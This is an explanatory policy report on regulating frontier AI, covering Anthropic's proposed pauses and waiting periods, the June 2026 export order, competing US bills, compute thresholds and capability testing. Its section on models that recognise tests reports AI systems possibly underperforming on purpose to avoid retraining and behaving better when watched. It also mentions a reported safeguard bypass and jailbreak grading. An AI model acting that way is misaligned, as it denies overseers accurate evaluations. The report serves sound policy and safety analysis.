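Three of these are mainly developer duties, but the blocking power, the waiting period and the industry-wide pace are limits. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that, for the industry-wide pace, Amodei suggests stopping a model's training or deployment if it crosses a capability threshold and its safety and security haven't improved to match. The model's capability triggers the limit, and the developer would have to show progress on safety before going further.

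The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without human involvement or understanding. Amodei points out that companies have long used AI for small parts of model development, such as writing code that filters training data, so a law can't simply forbid AI from helping. The wait would initially last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend it substantially. It would begin automatically after a large enough jump in capability, even if no test had found anything dangerous. Officials would therefore have less to argue about with the company, but they would still need a way to decide which jumps are large enough.

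Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to make later models more capable. The company can still use it for safety and security work, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) adds that the delay could grow over time. Anthropic also postponed training its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve security and alignment, and began moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work.

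Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Parekh says the pause will last until the company improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. This is a small-scale conditional limit, with a stated reason and a stated condition for ending it. But Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could end the pause at any time without improving the classifiers.

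OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something similar the same day. They want shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and they want companies to prove their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

### The June 2026 order

Amodei wants "a well-defined administrative process" for blocking decisions, to avoid arbitrary and secret ones. His company was subject to such a decision in June.

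On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order that set up voluntary reviews of frontier models. Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a confidential letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners anywhere, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

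Officials acted after an American company warned them that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, according to press reports cited in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The bypass reportedly gave users access to the models' full ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. The government didn't publish its evidence, so outsiders couldn't tell who was right.

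Commerce relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an export will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Officials have often sent similar letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered foreign nationals of every country.

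There was also doubt about whether Anthropic was exporting anything. A customer who types a question into Fable gets an answer but never receives the weights or source code. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce did not treat remote use of software as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department didn't already have that power.

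Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best reply available to the government, which is that access might eventually transfer some of the technology through distillation. A rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. The essay doubts that this is enough to make access an export. Engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the export rules don't treat showing that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

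The government soon began to loosen the restrictions. On 23 June a Fable customer with employees in Canada, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court to strike down the order. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, but he granted no such exemption for Fable. Anthropic said the government had approved the use of Mythos by American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. This created tiered access, though officials had published no criteria for joining the top tier. On 30 June Commerce withdrew the order, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.

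The episode shows that a government can stop a frontier model very quickly. If the bypass had been as dangerous as officials feared, that speed would have been valuable. But the order took a tool away from defenders as well as attackers, and left other developers unable to tell which findings would bring them a similar letter. It was also badly aimed, because it used export law to exclude foreigners when an American criminal could have used the same bypass. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't quickly distinguish them from foreign users.

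Just Security urged the Commerce Department to explain what the threat was, what would remove it and whether other companies' models had the same weakness. It also warned that without broader safety rules, the department might be left with only one-off private orders. That risk is probably the best practical argument for writing triggers into law, because without them an alarmed president will use whatever statute is available.

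### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

Eight days before Lutnick's letter, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. It defined catastrophic risk much as California does. It would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill that grew out of this draft.

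Anthropic circulated its own bill to lawmakers, and Politico published it on 16 October. Both this bill and the FRONTIER Act would require outside evaluators to check frontier developers for catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would require the evaluators to meet standards and be licensed. Under Anthropic's draft, they would register with the Commerce Department but certify themselves (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The developer could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

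The drafts also differ on stopping a model, and Hashim thinks Anthropic's version would make that very hard. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), that version would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

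Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes the procedure. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department, which would then have to petition a federal court and make the case itself. No other agency or official could suspend the model. Hashim adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, so a judge with no background in AI could set aside the findings of both.

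| | June 2026 order | Anthropic's leaked draft | Amodei's November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Department | Federal court, if Commerce petitions it | Government, through a defined process |
| What it can stop | Access by foreign persons | Release or use | Training, internal use or release |
| What triggers it | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Foreseeable and imminent mass harm | Unacceptable risk, or capability without matching safety |
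| When it takes effect | At once | After a court order | Not specified |

Anthropic's draft uses the same numbers as state law, but for a different purpose. In California, companies must assess and describe a foreseeable and material risk, while under Anthropic's draft the government must prove that a risk is imminent before it can act. Suppose evaluators find that a model gives expert help with a deadly virus, and that its filters fail once in ten thousand attempts. With millions of users, somebody will probably get past the filters, but nobody can say who or when. The risk is material, yet Commerce would struggle to show that it is imminent. It might be able to after the police had uncovered a plot, but by then the model could have been on sale for months.

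Safety advocates also objected to how the court would weigh the evidence. The judge would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He also thought the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model, because it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

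Anthropic had reasons to want strong protection against government action. Commerce had shut down its two models without warning, and the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February. An independent court and a demanding standard of proof would guard against a politically motivated order. But Congress could provide that protection without requiring proof of imminent catastrophe. For example, it could let an agency halt a model immediately for a couple of weeks on published grounds, and require the agency to justify any longer halt in court.

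Hashim prefers some of the draft's rules to those in the FRONTIER Act, including its rules on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. He also criticises the draft as too rigid. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and only Congress could tighten the rules, because the draft overrides state laws on frontier AI. That is an odd choice for a company that expects AI to advance so fast. Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, has said full recursive self-improvement might arrive next year.

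Anthropic's position on state laws has shifted several times. In June it asked Congress not to block them without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). The October draft would have overridden state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. By 30 November Amodei wanted federal law to be primarily "a floor rather than a ceiling", with companies remaining liable for harm caused by carelessness even when they comply with federal law (passages quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

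Neither bill is law. VandeHei and Allen reported on 2 December that Amodei's September appeal had produced no new legislation. If the current Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before a new one convenes in January, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

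### Regulatory capture and self-policing

David Sacks, Trump's adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of assessments and audits, but that the rules would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses now use. Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks had also asked in September why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down.

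Amodei answers the September question by saying that a company can slow itself down but not its competitors, and that a single defector could endanger everyone. His framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh, so a business that adapts a small model would pay nothing to comply. This largely answers the cost objection for small models, but it leaves their dangers unregulated, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about those dangers too. The objection is stronger for a young company that has just reached the frontier, because it would face the same fixed costs as Anthropic with far less revenue, just when it could become a serious competitor.

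Scientific American described sceptics who regard Anthropic's warnings as a business strategy that draws regulators' attention to the frontier while the company keeps racing towards it. Anthropic's proposals are easier to judge from outside than its motives. The October draft partly supports the charge of regulatory capture, because developers would have paid evaluators who certified themselves, and the government could rarely have stopped a release. The November principles would expose Anthropic to licensed testers, stricter state laws and a much broader government power to block releases. A legislature could adopt or improve them without trusting their author.

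Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues against letting AI companies police themselves. In September, Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have a government mandate and the threat of heavy fines behind them. An evaluator whom Anthropic invites in has neither. Karpf expects the arrangement to resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose false accounts Andersen approved.

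He is also concerned about pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn a fifth of what the company employees beside them earn will eventually apply for those jobs, and evaluators who earn the same will depend on the industry's money. By November Amodei agreed that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and proposed to make embedded evaluators a legal requirement. That would give evaluators a legal right of access, which the voluntary White House Accord does not, but it wouldn't settle who pays them or where they work next. A levy on developers, paid through a public agency, would reduce evaluators' dependence on any one company. Banning them from joining companies they had inspected would slow their movement into industry, though it might also make good evaluators harder to recruit.

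### Whether the trigger comes too late

A conditional limit does nothing until somebody finds the danger, and by then the model exists. A thief could copy its weights, or the company could already be using it to build the next one. Amodei's principles partly address this by requiring assessments when training and internal use begin, and by allowing the government to block either. Those powers may already matter. VandeHei and Allen cite November reporting that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees think their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones.

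Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks the proposed delays are helpful but far too short. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a model of AI development to estimate their effect. A 60-to-90-day wait on every improvement in the models, starting in January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. The six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model would delay them by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue.

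These are median estimates from a wide range of possible outcomes, and they depend on a forecast that AI will soon automate its own development. They are still well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. An agency could lengthen the wait, and blocking individual models could add more time, but only if officials were willing to use those powers against some of the country's most valuable companies.

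Lifland supports the blocking power but doubts that officials could use it without contested judgement calls, because nobody can assess these risks well. He would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research than wait for a model to cross a capability threshold without adequate safety. Such a cap would slow development before any test found a problem, and an inspector could check it by measuring how much computing power a company used. It would have the same problem as MIRI's treaty, though, because better algorithms let researchers do more with the same computing power.

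The time available also depends on China. According to Parekh, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of their Chinese rivals. A slowdown in the United States alone uses up that lead. Amodei would protect it with stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, an end to Chinese use of foreign data centres, better security for model weights and a crackdown on distillation. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, longer than any plausible lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without falling behind.

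## Whether capability can be measured well enough for law

Amodei would stop a model that crosses a capability threshold without adequate safety measures for that level, while Lifland would cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Either rule needs a number that an inspector can check and a court will accept. Governments can count the operations used to train a model, a figure the company knows in advance, or they can test what the trained model can do. Compute is easier to verify, but tests come much closer to measuring the danger.

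Training compute became the usual measure because for several years it predicted ability fairly well. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, attributes this to scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's performance to the compute and data used to train it. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this one:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

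Here C is training compute in FLOP, and loss measures how badly the model predicts text. Ten times as much compute cuts the first term by about 30%, so a developer can forecast the loss before paying for the training run. Compute is also a practical measure for a regulator because large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of electricity. Few companies can afford them, so a compute threshold exempts everyone else.

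The formula forecasts only how well a model will predict text, though, while legislators worry about hacking and weapons. Caputo notes that loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text, tracks many practical abilities reasonably well, but that models sometimes have abilities nobody forecast. Even when scaling laws worked best, a large amount of compute showed only that a model was probably very capable.

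### Capable models below the threshold

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason through a problem before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that it could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly fell below the compute threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tracks a capabilities index that combines scores from many tests. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since o1-mini and the related model o1-preview appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way.

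A newer model can use less training compute than the one it replaces. GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Compute still matters. The amount used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and companies would be unlikely to pay for that if they gained nothing from it.

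Developers can also make up for less training by using more compute when the model runs, letting it think for longer or try many answers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly or reasons at length. Gundlach and colleagues describe a simple model in which the two kinds of compute substitute evenly for each other. On that assumption, a model trained with a hundredth of the compute needs a hundred times as much for each answer. A company with millions of customers could not afford that, but someone who needs a single working exploit might. None of the compute thresholds Ansari reviewed takes into account the compute used to run a model.

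Distillation from a larger "teacher" model further weakens the link between compute and capability. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. A law that counts only the small model's own training leaves out most of the computation that made the model capable.

A legislature could add the teacher's compute to the total, but many similar questions would follow. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether to count the computing power that generates artificial training data, or a failed run that a company restarts from a saved copy. They also ask what happens if a model keeps learning while customers use it, or if a company takes a more efficient design discovered by a model above the threshold and uses it to train a successor below the threshold. Post-training used to take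 about 1% of the compute, but by 2025 observers put it at 10 to 20%, so how a law counts these later stages increasingly determines which models it covers. Lawmakers can answer these questions, but states may answer them differently, and companies will plan their training to stay just under the threshold.

### The arithmetic of a fixed ceiling

Suppose a law bans training runs above C operations. Researchers keep improving algorithms and data, and each year the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of k. After t years, a run at the ceiling achieves as much as a run of this size would have achieved when the law passed:

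C × k^t

Researchers call this the effective compute. To keep the permitted ability constant, the regulator would have to lower the ceiling to C ÷ k^t.

Epoch AI's best guess in February 2026 was that k is about 10, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. The table shows how many times more effective compute the same ceiling would then allow.

| Years after the law passes | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
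|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| 2 | 4 | 100 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,000 | 125,000 |

MIRI's proposed ceiling is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's. If k is 10, developers who obeyed MIRI's ceiling could within three years build models as capable as those Aguirre's ceiling would allow today. That would take ten years if k is 2, and less than two years if k is 50.

Other estimates differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that puts k between 2 and 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6, or 9 (range 3 to 40) for the models with the best algorithms. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the compute needed for an ability falls once a model has reached it. Companies often keep their training compute secret, so researchers have few data points. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency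 vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that this is also the largest source of uncertainty about whether AI could accelerate its own development without more chips.

Some evidence suggests that a ceiling would lower k. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern language models with an older design at different sizes, and finds that many efficiency gains are much larger in large models. By Epoch AI's account, the modern design was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If most progress depends on building ever larger models, a ceiling that prevents this would also slow efficiency gains. Epoch AI estimates from these results that k is only 2.23 at 10^23 operations, which over three years would multiply effective compute by 11 rather than 1,000. That would strengthen the case for a ceiling, but the experiments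 stopped at 10^18 operations, so the estimate extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. It also leaves out gains from better data and post-training.

Epoch AI also estimated in September 2026 that the price of reaching a given test score is falling 13-fold a year. This figure is easy to confuse with k, but it measures the cost of running a model, so it also reflects cheaper chips and competition between sellers. The rate varies greatly from test to test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of 3.23-fold on one mathematics test and 24.5-fold on another. A training ceiling wouldn't stop these prices from falling, and as they fall, people can afford to run a permitted model for much longer on each question.

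### What an ability test can prove

A dangerous-capability evaluation gives a model a task that resembles part of an attack and records whether it succeeds. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses short hacking exercises and simulations of whole attacks. In one simulation, The Last Ones, the model starts with initial access to a corporate network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts.

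A success shows that the model can do the task under those conditions, but not that it could attack a well-protected company, because The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A failure shows even less, since the tester may have stopped too soon or given the model poor tools. Test scores are therefore a lower bound on what a model can do.

AISI researchers have measured how much a model's test scores depend on when the tester cuts off an attempt. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 frontier models on seven sets of tasks in software, mathematics, medicine, cybersecurity and general expert knowledge. They limited each attempt to between 5 million and 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. This is roughly 10 to 1,000 times the usual limit. In cybersecurity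 and advanced mathematics, scores kept rising well beyond the usual limit, and newer models generally did better with the extra tokens. In medicine, every model's scores levelled off before reaching the study's limit.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeeded 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they did equally well on tasks that take about 14 hours. No model finished The Last Ones, a hacking exercise, on a budget below 30 million tokens. Attackers can easily afford such budgets, since a run of 100 million tokens on Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85. If a law set its limit at 8 hours of human work, whether the best models were legal would depend on how many tokens the tester used.

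Tools affect a model's performance as much as budgets do. Riegler and colleagues cite research in which the same model completed between 20% and 80% of 89 tasks, depending on the software around it. In their own experiment, they planted nine flaws in a program and asked a model small enough to run on a home computer to find them. It found all nine when given hand-written attack examples and automatic checks. Without them it couldn't trigger any, although it pointed to the right line of code for two. Most of the capability came from the surrounding software, which anyone could write after the model had passed its official test. Further training can also increase a model's ability after release, especially if its weights are public.

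Even a lower bound is unreliable if the scoring is wrong. Riegler and colleagues also made 225 automated attempts to get past the safeguards of each of two older models. An AI judge counted 40% of the attempts on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful, but a person who read those answers found no usable harmful content in any of them. For GPT-4o, the AI judge counted 61% as successful and the person counted 46%. A court that relied on the AI judge alone would have treated both models as dangerous. Only one person read the answers, though three automated graders also rated GPT-4o as far more harmful than Claude Sonnet 4.

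Good tests also go out of date quickly. AISI's short exercises take an expert up to 12 hours, and in 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly all of the longest ones, so AISI couldn't tell how much harder a task the models could handle. If a statute named particular exercises, those exercises could soon stop distinguishing a dangerous model from a far more dangerous one.

### Models that recognise a test

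Many models can tell when someone is testing them. The think tank IAPS explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that such a model might deliberately do badly on a test of biology or hacking because a high score could lead to retraining or keep it from being released. A model might also behave unusually well during a test of its honesty.

A model's ability to recognise tests has already made at least one safety assessment inconclusive. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, found no egregious misbehaviour in early tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But the model's output mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't think the results showed much either way, according to a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. When Anthropic then suppressed one of the model's internal representations of being tested, the model mentioned tests less often and its rate of misaligned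 behaviour rose moderately. That suggests some of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test, although altering a model's internal workings may have other effects too.

Other research is more reassuring. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that saying they are in a test has little effect on how reasoning models behave. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes eight experiments on 37 open models and warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the tester measured. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how easily models recognise a particular test, which could help evaluators replace the tests that models recognise most easily.

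Test recognition undermines tests of what a model *will* do more than tests of what it *can* do. A model can behave well because it suspects that someone is watching, but recognising a simulation doesn't give it the skill to break into a difficult system. A regulator can therefore trust a high score on a hacking test even if the model knew it was a test, but needs some evidence that the model was trying before trusting a low score. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need to examine models' internal workings to keep tests for loss of control useful. Developers can refuse this access unless the law requires it.

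### The supercomputer precedent

The United States has tried regulating by computing power before. In the 1990s exporters needed a licence to sell fast computers to countries such as Russia and China, where engineers might use them to design nuclear weapons. The government measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In 1996 the limit for civilian buyers in those countries was 7,000 MTOPS. Ordinary computers soon approached that speed, and a desktop computer that Apple released in 1999 was fast enough to fall under the controls. Presidents kept raising the limit in response, and by 2002 it was 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times as high.

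Buyers could also link many ordinary computers into a cluster that did the work of a controlled one. In 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, judged the system ineffective. The Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with a different measure of performance in 2006.

This history shows that officials can keep updating a technical limit for years, and that controls can stay focused on the fastest machines. But the government raised the limit because it could no longer control computers that were on sale everywhere, not because nuclear weapons had become less dangerous.

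A ceiling on AI training would come under the same pressure to rise as chips get cheaper, but it would also have to fall as better algorithms reduce the compute that a dangerous ability requires. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given ability 10-fold each year, the cost of training a model to that ability falls about 15-fold a year, and a $100 million training run would cost roughly $450,000 two years later. If they only halve the compute each year, the run would still cost about $11 million. At some point, a ceiling low enough to be safe covers more computers than any government can inspect. Barnett accepts this, so he wants research restricted as well.

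### How quickly abilities spread

Most people who get a dangerous AI capability won't have to train a model, because someone will publish one. AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking exercises as the best closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulations it was nearly seven months behind. In 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in hacking ability at 6 to 7 months in October 2026, and lists an earlier finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

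Open models may look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 sets of tasks and finds that open models trail by 4 to 6 months when the questions are public, but by 8 to 10 months when the questions are private. Open models are also less reliable on long tasks. In tests by the US standards agency, NIST (2026), the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed one such task, The Last Ones, in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two most capable closed models completed it in 6 and 7. However, an attacker who can repeat attempts cheaply may need only one to succeed.

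Gundlach and colleagues expect the gap to shrink in the long run. They compare a developer that spends $1,000 on training every year with one whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. The richer developer pulls ahead at first, but each extra operation improves its model less, while both benefit equally from better chips and algorithms. Eventually the two models predict text almost equally well. Gundlach and colleagues are less sure that this applies to models trained by reinforcement learning, which can learn skills that aren't in human text. Their data on models trained with few resources are also inconclusive.

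If abilities spread this fast, a limit on frontier developers in one country can only delay the danger. Supporters of limits reply that delay can be very valuable, and AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Judging by what Anthropic's partners found with Mythos, a lead of four to seven months gives defenders enough time to find many of the weaknesses that a later open-weight model could exploit.

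Finding a security flaw protects users only after they install the fix. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had used public Firefox security fixes that hadn't yet reached users to build working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Delay is therefore most useful where defenders can repair systems quickly, and much less useful where protection takes years to build. A global ceiling on capability could give defenders far more time than a national one, because nobody would have a more capable model to copy or distil.

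### What a workable legal measure would need

Compute is a reasonable way to decide which models to examine, but not which ones are dangerous. Ansari similarly considers compute thresholds useful as a first screen but insufficient alone. A statute would have to define which operations count, including those used to produce a model's teacher or its synthetic training data. It would also have to provide for testing small models that show unusual ability, or the next model like o1-mini would go untested. An agency could revise the threshold as k becomes clearer, provided it published its evidence.

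Tests would decide whether a restriction applies. The law could name the ability, such as breaking into well-protected systems without help, and let the agency replace the test exercises as models master them. Testers would need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, the best available tools, access to the model's internal workings, and enough computing power to check whether more would raise its score. They would also have to repeat the tests when better tools appear. If other testers can reproduce a high score, that is enough evidence for a temporary restriction that the developer can challenge. The developer's other duties should continue even after a low score, because it is too weak to prove that the model is safe.

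The law also has to specify what testers compare a model with. The June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models was hard to settle partly because there was no agreed measure. Anthropic has since drafted a scale that rates bypasses of a model's safeguards from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much ability the bypass adds, how broadly it applies, and how easy it is to find and to turn into an attack. A bypass scores 0 if a public tool could do the same thing about as quickly and easily.

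Comparing a model with public tools prevents governments from restricting it for something anyone can already do. But under this rule a dangerous ability would become legal as soon as an open-weight model had it, just as fast computers became legal to export once they were common. An absolute standard would avoid this, but would deny the ability to honest users of closed models even after criminals could download it. It is probably better to base restrictions on the comparison with public tools and require developers to report the absolute result as well. Officials would then know how dangerous public tools had become, even when restricting one more model would no longer help.

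## Which AI should fall under special rules

No agency can run expert hacking tests on every spam filter and chatbot, so a law first has to settle which systems need special rules. Legislators can select systems by their use, their capabilities or the compute used to build them, the company that built them, or how badly their failure would disrupt vital services. Each criterion can miss systems that matter. A capability threshold would exclude a crude statistical tool that rejects job applicants, despite its effect on the people rejected. A rule based on use could miss a model that can break into a bank if it has no official purpose.

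The usual terms can be confusing. EU law classifies the hiring tool as "high-risk" and the most capable general-purpose models as posing "systemic risk". Elsewhere, people often call those models "high-risk AI" too.

### Uses that the EU bans

The AI Act bans some uses outright. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from Germany's network regulator, lists eight that have been illegal since February 2025:

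- harmful manipulation and deception;
- exploiting vulnerable people;
- social scoring;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from their profile or personality alone;
- scraping faces indiscriminately to build a recognition database;
- reading emotions at work or in schools;
- inferring traits such as religion or sexual orientation from biometric data;
- live facial recognition by police in public places, with narrow exceptions.

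Similar software can fall under quite different rules. A call centre that uses webcams to track whether its staff are angry breaks the law. A shop that reads its customers' emotions from their faces is using high-risk AI, which is legal but regulated. Software that detects when a worker is tired doesn't count as emotion recognition, because the regulator considers fatigue a physical state.

From 2 December 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also bans AI that makes realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. According to the regulation's preamble, developers may still build the technical ability to produce such material. They may not release a system meant for this purpose, or one that lacks adequate safeguards and whose capabilities make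 such output "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible".

That is close to the triggered limits that Amodei and others want for frontier models. A legislature could use the same wording to ban the release of any model that foreseeably and repeatedly breaks into well-protected systems, unless its safeguards reliably prevent this. The rule would cover models of any size because it has no compute threshold. But it would not cover training or internal use, and judges would have to decide which safeguards are "reasonable and adequate".

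### The EU's high-risk list

According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, or a safety component of such a product. Or its purpose may be listed in Annex III. The eight areas in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections.

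"Essential" here describes the service a person needs, not the AI. The list covers AI that decides who gets public benefits, scores people's credit, prices life and health insurance, ranks emergency calls or prioritises emergency patients. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives draft examples of what is and isn't high-risk. Scoring someone for a mortgage is high-risk, but deciding how much an investor may borrow to trade shares is not, because the Commission doesn't regard such credit as essential.

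Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act lets a provider, the company that develops and sells a system, remove the system from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm. The system must do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepare material for an assessment. A system that profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates them from their personal data, always stays high-risk.

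Providers make this judgement themselves. They must document it before they sell the system, and they must also register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the reasoning. The Digital Omnibus kept the registration requirement but simplified it. Freshfields, a law firm, reads the Commission's draft guidance as exempting only components that are genuinely separable. Under that reading, a company can't easily split a hiring agent into small procedural steps and call each one harmless.

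The European Commission's *Employment*, another set of draft examples, shows how the exemption applies to hiring. A tool that scores applicants and shortlists the "top 5" is high-risk even though a recruiter can overrule it, because its ranking is a primary input to the decision. A tool that only sorts CV information into a searchable database is exempt, as is one that schedules interviews. A tool that helps applicants improve their own CVs is outside the category altogether because the employer doesn't control it.

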